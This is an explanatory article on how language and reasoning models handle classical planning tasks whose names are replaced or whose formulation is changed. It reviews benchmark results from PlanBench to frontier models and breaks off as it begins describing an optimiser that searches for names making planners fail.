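# How reasoning models cope when the same planning problem is stated in a different form

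## Planning problems and what makes two of them equivalent

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. In a typical problem, a truck must carry a package from Paris to London, or a robot arm must rearrange a pile of blocks. The Stanford Research Institute developed STRIPS, one of the first planning programs, in 1971. According to *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024), the actions STRIPS planned for a robot named Shakey included moving between locations, pushing objects and blocking doors with them.

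Since 2022 researchers have also been giving planning problems to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large collections of text how to continue a piece of writing. Planning problems suit such tests because a researcher can rename everything in one, or retell it as a different story, without changing its solutions. If a model solves a problem in one form and fails it in another, its performance depends in some way on the form. How much this result tells us depends on what "the same problem" means, which planning research defines precisely in several ways.

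### Planning tasks and the programs that solve them

A planning task consists of a set F of facts, a set A of actions, a starting state I and a goal G. A fact is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the red block is on the table". A state is the set of facts that are true at some moment, and every fact outside the set counts as false. I is the state at the beginning, and G is the set of facts that must be true at the end. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), the facts it needs; add effects add(a), the facts it makes true; and delete effects del(a), the facts it makes false. A state s allows the action when pre(a) ⊆ s, and carrying it out gives the new state

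s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

Applying an action removes its deleted facts from the state and then adds its added facts. A plan is a sequence of actions, starting from I, in which each action is allowed in the state where it is applied and the last state contains all of G. This is called classical planning, and it makes the simplifying assumptions that nothing happens by chance, nothing is hidden, and only actions change the state.

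*PDDL* (Howe, Knoblock and colleagues, 1998) defined the standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), for a planning competition that year. A PDDL description has two files. The domain file holds the rules that a family of tasks shares, and this set of rules is called a planning domain. It consists of the types of action and the predicates, which are fact templates such as on(x, y). The task file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal.

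A classical planner, such as Fast Downward or LAMA, is a search program that reads the two files and looks for a plan. A validator has the easier job of executing a proposed plan step by step and reporting whether every action was allowed and whether the goal holds at the end. Most studies use a validator called VAL. Checking by execution matters because a task usually has many plans. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) prints a sample answer in which GPT-4 takes six steps where the reference plan takes four, because it moves a block that it could have left alone. The plan is still valid and the validator accepts it, but a comparison with the reference plan would have marked it wrong.

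Language models, by contrast, write a plan as text, with no guarantee that it is valid or that they will find one where one exists. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, such as DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave all three the PDDL files directly. PlanBench instead uses templates to translate the formal task into English, then translates the model's English plan back into PDDL so that VAL can check it.

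### When two tasks are the same

Lequen, Cooper and Maris (2024), in *Homomorphisms and Embeddings of STRIPS Planning Models*, explain the idea with a Rubik's cube. Recolour it consistently, yellow to purple and so on, and any sequence of turns that solves the old cube solves the new one. Their definition makes this exact. An isomorphism from a task (F, A, I, G) to a task (F′, A′, I′, G′) is a pair of one-to-one mappings, φ from the whole of F onto the whole of F′ and ψ from the whole of A onto the whole of A′, such that

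- for every action a, pre(ψ(a)) = φ(pre(a)), add(ψ(a)) = φ(add(a)) and del(ψ(a)) = φ(del(a));
- φ(I) = I′ and φ(G) = G′.

(Applying φ to a set means applying it to each member.)

It follows that a₁, …, aₖ is a plan for the original task exactly when ψ(a₁), …, ψ(aₖ) is a plan for its counterpart. The two sequences start in matching states, since φ(I) = I′. If they have reached matching states s and φ(s), the next action a can be applied in s when pre(a) ⊆ s. Because φ is one-to-one, this holds exactly when φ(pre(a)) ⊆ φ(s), which is the condition for applying ψ(a) in φ(s). After the step, the states are (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a) and (φ(s) \ φ(del(a))) ∪ φ(add(a)). They still match, because φ maps the first to the second. In the final states s and φ(s), G ⊆ s exactly when G′ ⊆ φ(s).

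φ must be one-to-one. If it sent two facts to the same new fact, an action that deleted one would also delete the other, and the two runs would no longer match. When φ is one-to-one, the properties of the plans carry over, including how many there are, how long the shortest is, and whether any exists.

Lequen and colleagues prove that finding an isomorphism between two given planning tasks is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Benchmark makers don't face this difficulty because they choose the mapping first and use it to generate the second version of the task.

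### A worked example with two blocks

Blocksworld is a planning domain with a table, some blocks and one hand. The hand can hold one block at a time and can take only a clear block, one with nothing on top of it. In one problem with two blocks, red sits on blue, blue is on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have blue on red. The shortest plan has four steps: unstack red from blue, put red down, pick blue up, and stack blue on red.

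Written out formally, the task has nine facts and eight actions. Each block can be clear, on the table or in the hand (six facts), either block can be on the other (two), and the hand can be empty (one). The eight actions are picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking each block.

PlanBench includes a renamed Blocksworld called Mystery Blocksworld, on which early language models did much worse than on the original. "Province" stands for clear, "planet" for on the table, "harmony" for the empty hand, "pain" for being in the hand, and "craves" for sitting on. The actions become these:

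| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | attack x | province x, planet x, harmony | pain x | province x, planet x, harmony |
| put down x | succumb x | pain x | province x, planet x, harmony | pain x |
| stack x on y | overcome x from y | province y, pain x | harmony, province x, x craves y | province y, pain x |
| unstack x from y | feast x from y | x craves y, province x, harmony | pain x, province y | x craves y, province x, harmony |

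The red block is object a and the blue block is object b. At the start, a craves b, and the facts planet b, province a and harmony are true. The goal is that b craves a. The translated plan follows.

| Original step | Translated step | Facts it needs | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| unstack red from blue | feast a from b | a craves b, province a, harmony | planet b, province b, pain a |
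| put down red | succumb a | pain a | planet a, planet b, province a, province b, harmony |
| pick up blue | attack b | province b, planet b, harmony | planet a, province a, pain b |
| stack blue on red | overcome b from a | province a, pain b | planet a, province b, harmony, b craves a |

The starting state contains all the facts that "feast" requires, and each later step's required facts are in the row above it. The last row contains the goal. A reader can check all this without knowing that the objects are blocks, and a validator checks it the same way.

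Valmeekam and colleagues note that the original and renamed versions are identical for a standard planner. This is true of the formal tasks, but the two English prompts given to a language model differ in style and in how much they spell out, as well as in names. The Blocksworld prompt describes the rules in ordinary sentences and leaves out that a block ends up on the table when the hand puts it down, and that a lifted block is no longer where it was. Anyone who knows what blocks are can fill that in. The Mystery prompt lists every precondition and effect, which is necessary because common sense doesn't tell a reader what happens when a province succumbs.

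### Four relations, from strict to loose

Researchers use words like "equivalent" and "isomorphic" for several different relations between problems. Four of these, from strictest to loosest, are renaming, retelling, re-encoding and reduction.

Renaming consistently replaces the names of actions, predicates or objects and changes nothing else. It can also be partial, replacing only some of these names. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) contains a proof for the case where only the objects are renamed: a sequence of actions reaches the goal exactly when its renamed version does. Renaming was used to disguise planning problems before language models existed. For the 1998 competition, Drew McDermott wrote a "mystery" domain with meaningless names for objects and operators. Howe and Dahlman (2002) point out in *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark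 Comparison in Planning* that the competition's two mystery domains were really logistics problems.

Retelling moves the task into a new setting that makes sense by itself. The two-block swap could become an office reorganization in which Ana reports to Ben and the firm wants Ben to report to Ana. Only one person at a time may be between posts, nobody can move while someone reports to them, and no one may have more than one direct report. The mapping can still be an isomorphism, with "reports to" for "sits on" and "between posts" for "in the hand". But readers bring expectations to the new setting. Real managers often have several direct reports, so the text has to rule that out explicitly, and a careless writer can add or drop a rule without noticing.

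Outside planning, the word "isomorphic" can mean something weaker. *IsoSci* (2026), a benchmark of science questions, pairs problems from two different sciences. The solutions to the two problems match step for step but must use no knowledge in common. A model may therefore fail one problem of a pair because it doesn't know the relevant law. A planning task states its own rules, so a model is much less likely to fail it for this reason.

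Re-encoding describes the same possible situations, and the same moves between them, with different facts, actions or notation. The two-block swap can reach only five states, which its moves connect in a row: red on blue, red in the hand, both on the table, blue in the hand, blue on red. The task can therefore be rewritten as a walk along five squares from one end to the other, with five facts ("the walker is on square 1" and so on) and eight actions, one for each step between neighbours in either direction. "Unstack red from blue" becomes "go from square 1 to square 2", and the four-step plan becomes four steps to the right. Lequen and colleagues use the same construction to turn any network into a planning task. The two versions are not isomorphic in their sense, because the blocks version has nine facts and the walk has five, so the facts can't be matched one to one, but plans still translate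 exactly between them.

Re-encodings can also be looser than this. In *D-VAL*, Shrinah, Long and Eder (2021) call two planning domains functionally equivalent when, after a suitable renaming of predicates, the same end states can be reached from the same starting states, whatever actions lead there. This definition allows for macro-operators, which are single actions that combine a sequence of others. If Blocksworld is given one action for "unstack and put down" and another for "pick up and stack", the swap takes two steps. The same tasks can be solved, but the shortest plans get shorter, so anyone who measures difficulty by plan length has to say which encoding they used.

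Reduction requires only a rule for turning one problem into another and turning solutions back. The planner blackbox, one of those that Howe and Dahlman tested, converts a planning problem into a Boolean satisfiability problem, where the task is to set a list of true-or-false variables so that a large formula is true. A common conversion uses one variable for every fact at every moment and one for every action at every step, so the two-block swap with four steps needs 9 × 5 + 8 × 4 = 77 variables. Any setting that satisfies the formula gives a plan. But someone who saw only the formula would see no blocks, no order of events and nothing to simulate. They would start by trying values and working out the consequences, instead of thinking forwards through moves. Inverted problems, which reverse a rule or an objective and adjust the data to match, also belong towards this loose end of the scale.

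### Why equal solutions do not mean equal effort

When two planning problems are isomorphic, each plan for one corresponds to a plan for the other, but a particular solver may still find one problem harder than the other. The looser relations guarantee even less.

Equivalent descriptions can differ enormously in length. With two blocks, the five-square walk is a good description. With ten blocks, Blocksworld has 121 facts, 200 actions and 104,906,621 reachable states, though the domain file stays the same length. A map of those states would have the same plans as the short description but would be too long for any sensible prompt.

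Even a plain renaming can make a planning problem longer for a language model, because random strings usually break up into more tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, than ordinary words do. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote substantially more reasoning tokens on tasks with random names than on the originals, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. A model that runs out of tokens scores the same as one that didn't know how to solve the task, so some of the apparent loss of ability under renaming may be due to the token limit.

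The way a problem is stated also affects classical planners, and researchers have studied this for decades. In *Planning using Transformation between Equivalent Formalisms*, Bäckström (1994) adapted one planner to run on two notations that can express exactly the same problems. One of the translations between the notations was quick to compute but made the planner's search space polynomially or even exponentially larger.

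Planning researchers have mostly treated reformulation as an opportunity to make problems easier. Alarnaouti, Baryannis and Vallati (2023), in *Reformulation Techniques for Automated Planning*, trace this idea back to the 1960s and review 54 studies of it in classical planning. Their running example is Gripper, in which a robot with two grippers carries balls from one room to another. The balls are interchangeable, but the usual description gives each its own name, so a planner may explore every order of carrying them separately. With ten balls there are 3,628,800 orders. A "bagged" description removes these duplicates by replacing the named balls with a count for each room. Macro-operators, which combine several actions into one, help by shortening plans, but they also give the planner more actions to choose from at every step and can slow it down. Skill at reformulation is hard to pass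 on, and *Analyzing Search Topology Without Running Any Search* (2014) calls reformulation "a black art" even for the developer of the planner in question.

Much smaller changes matter too. Howe and Dahlman made ten copies of each problem, shuffling the order in which the files list actions and preconditions, which doesn't affect the meaning. All 13 planners they tested solved some copies of a problem and failed others. This happened on 3 to 4% of the problems for the least sensitive planners and about 40% for the most sensitive. Vallati, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines*, reran most of a 2014 competition with 50 random orderings of each domain. The planner Probe, eighth on its median performance, could have come second or eleventh depending on the orderings. They suspect the cause is tie-breaking, because many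 planners take whichever option is listed first or last when several look equally good. Riddle, Holte and Barley, in *Does Representation Matter in the Planning Competition?*, went further and wrote Blocksworld in six different ways. The ranking of seven planners would have changed with each one.

More recent planners are also sensitive to how a problem is written. Georgievski, Tekin and Aiello (2026), in *The Energy Impact of Domain Model Design in Classical Planning*, measured how much electricity five planners use. Reordering the file changed the energy use of the three built on Fast Downward by less than 1% on average. But adding a parameter that does nothing to every Blocksworld action made one of those three use more than eleven times as much energy and fail on a problem it had previously solved.

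If a language model's accuracy changes under a re-encoding, that alone proves little about whether it can plan, because re-encoding can also change the performance of classical planners, which are not suspected of pattern matching. Renaming is a cleaner test, because a classical planner's search doesn't use the meanings of names, and Corrêa and colleagues carry the planners' scores over from the original tasks to the renamed ones. According to Vallati and colleagues, Fast Downward sorts actions alphabetically before it starts, so new names could in principle change the order of actions and how the planner breaks ties. But that effect would come from the spelling, so a misleading name would do no more harm than a random one.

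A planner that learns from examples can also be designed so that names don't affect it. *GADAR* (2026) presents one that converts every task into a graph before learning. Whenever its developers change the conversion, an automatic test renames all the predicates, actions, types and objects in a task and checks that the resulting graph is identical. Language models have no such guarantee, because the names are part of the text they process.

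## Replacing meaningful names with arbitrary ones

Renaming tests whether a language model can plan without familiar words. A researcher replaces the names in a set of planning tasks, gives a model both versions and compares the scores. The reformulation gap is the model's accuracy on the original version minus its accuracy on the equivalent one, in percentage points. Standard language models from 2022 to 2024 lost nearly all their accuracy when the names changed. The best reasoning model tested so far loses about four points.

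### Making and marking a renamed test

Two PDDL files describe each task. A short program lists the names to replace, which in Blocksworld are those of the four actions, the five predicates and the blocks. It leaves PDDL's keywords and the order of the objects that each action takes unchanged. The program picks a different new name for every old one and substitutes it wherever the old name occurs in both files. A single mistake can ruin the task. For example, if "holding" became one string in the action that picks a block up and another in the action that puts it down, the hand could never put a block down.

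Valmeekam and colleagues supplied PlanBench with two kinds of new name: ordinary words that have nothing to do with blocks, and random strings of letters and digits. The strings in this table come from a newer set, which Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) made for *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*

| Kind of name | Blocksworld | Irrelevant word | Random string |
|---|---|---|---|
| action | unstack | feast | wio5amhq7814n006 |
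| action | put down | succumb | kip9uw781pv62umn |
| predicate | clear | province | tv30k33pzoulq16w |
| predicate | on | craves | b6e9q4r60gagvdcn |

One task in the newer set is the same swap as the two-block example above, with two spare blocks added and the names replaced. Object 1 is on object 2, and the goal is to have object 2 on object 1. The answer from o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, began with "wio5amhq7814n006 object_1 object_2". To mark the answer, a program uses the list of replacements to translate each step back before passing it to the validator. The first step becomes "unstack object 1 from object 2", and the second, which starts with "kip9uw781pv62umn", becomes "put down object 1". Running the validator directly on the renamed files would give the same verdict, because the renamed and original tasks are isomorphic.

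The marking rules affect the score. In PlanBench, a model must write one action per line, and its answer counts as wrong if the program can't extract a plan from it. o1-preview did not always keep to the format, so Valmeekam and colleagues used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to convert its answers to PDDL before validation. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) counts an answer as a failure if it contains any action name that is missing from the renamed domain. A model that recognizes the original domain and replies "unstack" therefore gets no credit, even if its plan would have worked. Failures on renamed tasks thus include some copying and formatting errors as well as planning errors.

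### The early models

Drew McDermott disguised logistics problems for the 1998 planning competition to check that the planners worked in any domain, without special knowledge of particular ones. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) investigated the same question in language models in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. Names like "pick up" and "on the table" connect a task to what a model has learned about objects and hands, even when the prompt states all the rules. They wanted to know how much of the models' performance came from the rules and how much from these associations.

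They used several kinds of prompt on 600 Blocksworld tasks, each with three to five blocks. Some prompts were in English and some in PDDL, and some included a solved example. In one kind, a form of chain-of-thought prompting, the example also included the state before and after every action and the reason the action was allowed, and the model had to answer in the same way. The table shows how many of the 600 tasks GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, solved.

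| Prompt | Original names | Irrelevant words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| English, one example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| English, example with states written out | 214 | 54 | not reported |
| PDDL, no example | 106 | 3 | not reported |
| PDDL, one example | 75 | 17 | not reported |

The PDDL rows show the effect of renaming most clearly, because the English prompts for the two versions also differ in wording. In the PDDL prompts, mainly the names change, and GPT-4 still fell from 106 solved tasks to 3.

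Chain-of-thought prompting doubled the number of renamed tasks solved, from 26 to 54. Valmeekam and colleagues say that the prompting made no significant difference, but this is clearly right only for the original tasks, where the number rose from 206 to 214. Although the model still solved only 9% of the renamed tasks, the increase was an early sign that writing out the states helps a model that can't rely on meaningful names. Reasoning models later learned to write out intermediate steps without being prompted.

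With the English prompts, GPT-3.5 solved none of the 600 tasks with irrelevant words and none with random strings. In most cases it replied that the problem had no solution.

Two further experiments in the same study showed that GPT-4's failed plans for the renamed tasks weren't close to correct. In the first, VAL identified the errors in a plan and GPT-4 tried again, up to 15 times. GPT-4 eventually solved 41 of 50 Blocksworld tasks that it had first failed, but only 5 of 50 in Mystery Blocksworld. In the second, the researchers gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a classical planner that starts from a rough plan and repairs it. Starting from an empty plan, LPG needed an average of 15.8 search steps with either set of names. Starting from GPT-4's plans, it needed 8.9 steps on the original tasks and 16.1 on the renamed ones.

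The study also gave 50 volunteers one Blocksworld task each, and 39 (78%) found a valid plan. They saw only the ordinary version, so the experiment can't show whether renaming affects people as much as it affects GPT-4. People would probably do worse on the renamed version too, since a page of rules about provinces and harmony is tiring to follow.

By September 2024 many larger models had appeared, and Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested ten of them on the same 600 Blocksworld tasks, both in their original form and renamed with irrelevant words. The best standard model on the original tasks was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which solved 62.6%. No model solved even 5% of the renamed ones. GPT-4 still had the highest score on the renamed tasks, with the 26 it had solved the year before, although several newer models had overtaken it on the originals. Claude 3 Opus, for example, solved up to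 59.3% of the original tasks but at most 1.3% of the renamed ones.

The renamed results cover only nine of the ten models, because Gemini 1.5 Pro's safety filter blocked all of its answers, with a "medium" rating for dangerous content. The words "attack", "pain" and "succumb" probably triggered the filter, since they keep their usual associations even when their meanings are irrelevant to the problem.

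Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a prompt that explained what every new name stood for, suggested solving the task in terms of blocks, and reminded the model to translate the answer back. GPT-4 solved 10% of the tasks this way, compared with about 35% in their original form. Language models are good at translation, so a model able to combine translation with planning should have recovered most of the accuracy lost to renaming.

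These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They come from models that answered immediately or after a short explanation, and the best of these models couldn't reliably solve the original tasks with three to five blocks either.

### The first reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in September 2024, and Valmeekam and colleagues tested both within a week. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), published that October, added results in a second domain, Logistics, in which trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. None of the tests in this table gave the models solved examples.

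| Tasks | o1-preview | Average time | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (600) | 97.8% | 40 s | 56.6% |
| Irrelevant words (600) | 52.8% | 83 s | 19.1% |
| Random strings (600) | 37.3% | 111 s | 3.5% |
| Logistics (200) | 94% | 84 s | not tested |
| Logistics, random strings (200) | 52% | 167 s | not tested |

The classical planner Fast Downward solved every one of these tasks, at a fraction of a second each.

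o1-preview was the first model to do more than scrape a few renamed tasks. It solved 317 of the 600 with irrelevant words, where no earlier model had solved more than 26 with the standard prompts. Even so, its reformulation gaps are enormous: 45 points for irrelevant words, and about 60 for random strings. The gap for Llama 3.1 405B, taking its best score on each version, was about 59 points. Anyone who looked only at the gaps would conclude that o1-preview was no improvement. Its scores on the renamed tasks show how much had changed.

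o1-preview also took twice as long per task with irrelevant words as with the original names, and nearly three times as long with random strings. Renaming didn't change the solutions, so the extra time must have gone into dealing with the description. Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that the number of reasoning tokens levelled off on harder tasks and suspected that OpenAI had capped it in this early release. If so, the cap would have hurt the renamed versions most, and the accuracy gap between them and the original may have been smaller without it.

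The 15-point difference between the two renamed sets in the table has at least three possible causes. Random strings may be harder than irrelevant words, but the set with random strings also used a new prompt format. The third possible cause is the reason the researchers made the new set: Mystery Blocksworld had been public for about two years and could have entered o1's training data. The whole effect is unlikely to be specific to Blocksworld, since o1-preview also lost 42 points on Logistics under a newly made renaming.

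One solved example in the prompt had helped GPT-4 on the renamed tasks, but it lowered o1-preview's score on the tasks with irrelevant words from 52.8% to 41.6%.

o1-preview also became less reliable about which problems have a solution. Valmeekam and colleagues changed the goals of 100 tasks to make them impossible. o1-preview correctly said so for 27% of them with the original names and for 16% with random strings. With the original names it never called a solvable task impossible. With random strings it did so for 11.5% of the 600 solvable tasks. (The prompts for the renamed tasks contained a solved example and the others didn't, so this comparison isn't perfectly clean either.)

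Tasks with three to five blocks had become too easy to be much use as a baseline, since o1-preview already solved 97.8% of them with the original names. On 110 larger Blocksworld tasks, with 6 to 20 blocks and the original names, it solved only 23.6%. A fair test of newer models needed larger problems and more than one or two domains.

### Eight competition domains

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp provide both. They published the first version of their study as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, with results for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and later extended it to newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, 360 in total. Because the tasks are new, they are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. They are also much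 bigger than PlanBench's. The Blocksworld tasks have from 5 to 477 blocks, and the longest plan LAMA found for any of them has 1,194 steps.

Every model received the PDDL files in a single prompt, with a list of common mistakes and solved examples from two other domains. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. VAL checked the plans. For the renamed version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects with random strings. Since both versions are in PDDL, this is a much purer renaming than the one in PlanBench's English prompts.

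| Solver | Original (of 360) | Renamed (of 360) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 3.9 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 | 2.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more of the original tasks than the best classical planner, and 3 fewer of the renamed ones. Two years earlier, its predecessors could barely handle five blocks with unfamiliar names. A model that solves 231 large tasks written in random strings must get most of the information it needs from the rules. This result rules out one strong reading of the early experiments, that language models can only plan by matching familiar words.

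The progress isn't uniform, though. GPT-5 solved 50 more of the original tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 6 more of the renamed ones. A small gap between original and renamed scores also doesn't require high scores, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap is even smaller than its successor's while its scores are far lower.

Results in some domains changed more than the totals did. This table gives the first version's results in each domain, with the number of original tasks solved (out of 45) before the arrow and the number of renamed tasks solved after it.

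| Domain | What a plan must do | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | rearrange stacks of blocks | 19 → 3 | 21 → 28 | 21 → 12 |
| Childsnack | serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 33 → 28 | 38 → 25 | 38 → 33 |
| Floortile | paint a pattern on floor tiles with several robots | 5 → 0 | 6 → 5 | 10 → 3 |
| Miconic | take passengers to their floors in a lift | 27 → 14 | 23 → 9 | 35 → 28 |
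| Rovers | collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 9 → 5 | 6 → 8 | 14 → 10 |
| Sokoban | push boxes to their places on a grid | 10 → 0 | 9 → 5 | 15 → 7 |
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts | 38 → 34 | 30 → 39 | 45 → 38 |
| Transport | deliver packages by road | 16 → 9 | 22 → 27 | 27 → 21 |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 solved fewer tasks in all eight domains after renaming. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved fewer in four domains and more in the other four (Blocksworld, Rovers, Spanner and Transport). It solved 23 more tasks in the domains where it improved and 32 fewer in the others, a net loss of nine. Its total was almost unaffected by renaming, but its results in some domains changed more. In Miconic, for example, it solved less than half as many tasks as before.

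At least two things could explain the surprising result that a model did better with random strings. The first is luck. The model attempted each of the 45 tasks only once, so some of the change must be due to chance, and another run would have given a somewhat different count. A significance test is needed to judge how large a difference luck can produce. The second is additional reasoning. On the tasks it solved, Gemini 2.5 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens with the new names than with the old, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did later. Corrêa and colleagues take this as a sign that the model needs more computation to make up for the missing meanings. Scores could rise if the additional reasoning also sometimes catches mistakes that the model would have made on the familiar version, but nobody has tested this directly.

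More reasoning doesn't always help. DeepSeek-R1 spent over 30 minutes on a few of the renamed tasks and got all of those wrong.

Random strings don't always hide what a domain is about, because its structure can reveal it. Corrêa and colleagues found that a model recognised four of the eight renamed domains and never recognised the other four. Rules with one relation between pairs of objects, and four actions that undo each other in pairs, look like Blocksworld to anyone who has seen enough planning problems. A model that makes the connection can use what it knows about stacking blocks to solve the task, then translate the plan back into the random names. This is a legitimate approach, and Valmeekam and colleagues had tried to get GPT-4 to use it without much success. But it means that scores on renamed tasks can still reflect background knowledge, so the domains that the model never recognised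 give a cleaner measurement of planning without it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the newest model with published results of this kind. No results seem to be available yet for models released since mid-2026, so it is unknown whether the remaining gap has closed. The evidence covers OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-5, Google's up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, and older models from Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and others.

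### Replacing the names a few at a time

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi's October 2026 paper mainly tests Qwen 2.5-72B, a standard language model from 2024 that was not trained to reason at length, so its results provide little evidence about what current reasoning models can do. The design is still useful because it changes the names gradually and uses the same tasks throughout.

The experiment uses 40 Blocksworld tasks. Debnath and colleagues found each task's shortest plan with a breadth-first search, which tries all plans of one step, then all plans of two steps, and so on. They kept only tasks the search could solve within a modest limit, so the tasks are small, with shortest plans of at most ten steps. They replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the action and predicate names with meaningless strings. The model received the complete PDDL files but no examples.

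| Names replaced | Tasks solved (of 40) | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4% |

The last column gives the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with each result. With only 40 tasks, these ranges are wide, and even those for 0% and 100% of names replaced overlap slightly. Debnath and colleagues sensibly rely on the difference between these two rows rather than on differences between neighbouring ones. Blocksworld has only nine action and predicate names, so "25%" means about two of them, and which two could matter a good deal, since losing "on" might be worse than losing "hand empty".

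Qwen 2.5-72B always attempted a plan, unlike GPT-3.5, which had usually declared the renamed tasks impossible. Its additional failures were malformed actions and actions that weren't allowed in the current state. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole 27.5-point drop to how easily the model can interpret the vocabulary. That claim is a little too strong, because unfamiliar strings are also harder to copy accurately, and a malformed action may just be a copying error. The design does rule out differences in the underlying problems as a cause of the drop.

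In a second experiment in the same paper, Debnath and colleagues compared ordinary Blocksworld with a renamed version whose tasks they had generated separately. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% of the original tasks and 35% of the renamed ones, so renaming seemed to do no harm. The smaller Qwen 2.5-14B fell from 40% to zero, and Google's Gemma 2 9B from 40% to 27.5%. Debnath and colleagues can't explain the pattern. But the larger Qwen model had solved 67.5% of one set of ordinary Blocksworld tasks and only 30% of another. When the choice of tasks can change the score that much, an unpaired comparison on 40 tasks can easily hide a real effect of renaming or create a false one.

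### Words, placeholders or random strings

The new names in a renamed problem might be irrelevant words, random strings or placeholders such as "term1" and "term2", although researchers sometimes write as if there were a single "renamed version". It isn't obvious which kind should be hardest. Irrelevant words are short and easy to copy, but their ordinary meanings may interfere. Random strings avoid that problem because they have no meaning, but they are long. Placeholders are both short and meaningless, but they look alike.

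Blocksworld results differ on whether irrelevant words or random strings make harder replacement names. GPT-4, with one example in the prompt, solved 26 tasks with irrelevant words and 12 with random strings. Both o1 models also did worse with random strings, though for them the prompt format changed as well. *EvoPlan* (2026), which describes a system where a language model proposes plans and repairs them in a loop, reports the opposite order for the reasoning model Qwen3-32B. The irrelevant words made its reasoning longer, and the system needed a larger reasoning budget per call to beat the 70% scored by an earlier method. Models that had to write plans directly, without the loop, solved none of the renamed tasks in either version. That is far below what Corrêa and colleagues found for frontier models, and it shows that smaller models tested in 2026 can still do as poorly as models did in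 2023.

The only comparison of all three kinds of name comes from outside planning. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tests models on games that, like PDDL tasks, come with a complete formal description of their rules. The models had to work out how a game's state changes over several steps, and their scores were averaged over 35 games. When names were replaced, models scored higher with random strings than with dictionary words or placeholders. The paper suggests this is because random strings carry no misleading meanings and are easy to tell apart, whereas a model can confuse "term17" with "term71". This is plausible, but following a game's rules forward is easier than finding a plan, so the ranking might be different in planning.

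Even among replacement names of one kind, the particular choice may matter. PlanBench's Mystery Blocksworld uses a single set of words, and nearly every early result depends on it. If "craves" is an unusually good or bad name for "is on top of", all those scores are biased in the same way, however many tasks the benchmark contains. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) avoids this by using 15 sets of names for each of 300 four-block puzzles, or 4,500 combinations. This lets researchers separate the effect of losing the familiar names from the effect of one particular replacement.

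All of these studies chose their new names without first checking how much the names lowered models' performance. Average results over such names show how well a model handles a problem stated in unfamiliar terms, but not how badly it can do. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) instead uses an optimiser to search for names that make a model fail.

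## Names chosen to make a model fail

The same tasks can be much harder under one set of new names than under another. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, the same four-block puzzles under 20 sets of new names. It solved 96% of the puzzles with the original names. With the new names, it solved between 5% and 65% depending on the set, and about 26% on average.

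A model's average-case score is the mean share of tasks it solves across renamings drawn at random from some source, such as a dictionary. Its worst-case score is the lowest share it solves under any allowed renaming. For a classical planner, the two scores are practically the same. For QwQ-32B, the average is about 26% and the worst case is at most 5%. The 5% comes from 20 sets of names, and another set might give a lower score.

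Nobody can test every possible renaming, so finding one that makes a model fail takes some kind of search. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found the same difficulty with ordinary prompts. In its tests of ChatGPT and six open models, it was hard to predict which wording of a request would do worst. In *Same Question, Different Words* (2025), Llama-2-13b-chat could score twice as high on quality with the best of several equivalent wordings as with the worst.

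### Training a model to choose the names

In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, from November 2026, Stephen Obadinma and Xiaodan Zhu automated the search for planning tasks. They look for the renaming f that minimises

E[P(the plan reaches the goal | f, t)],

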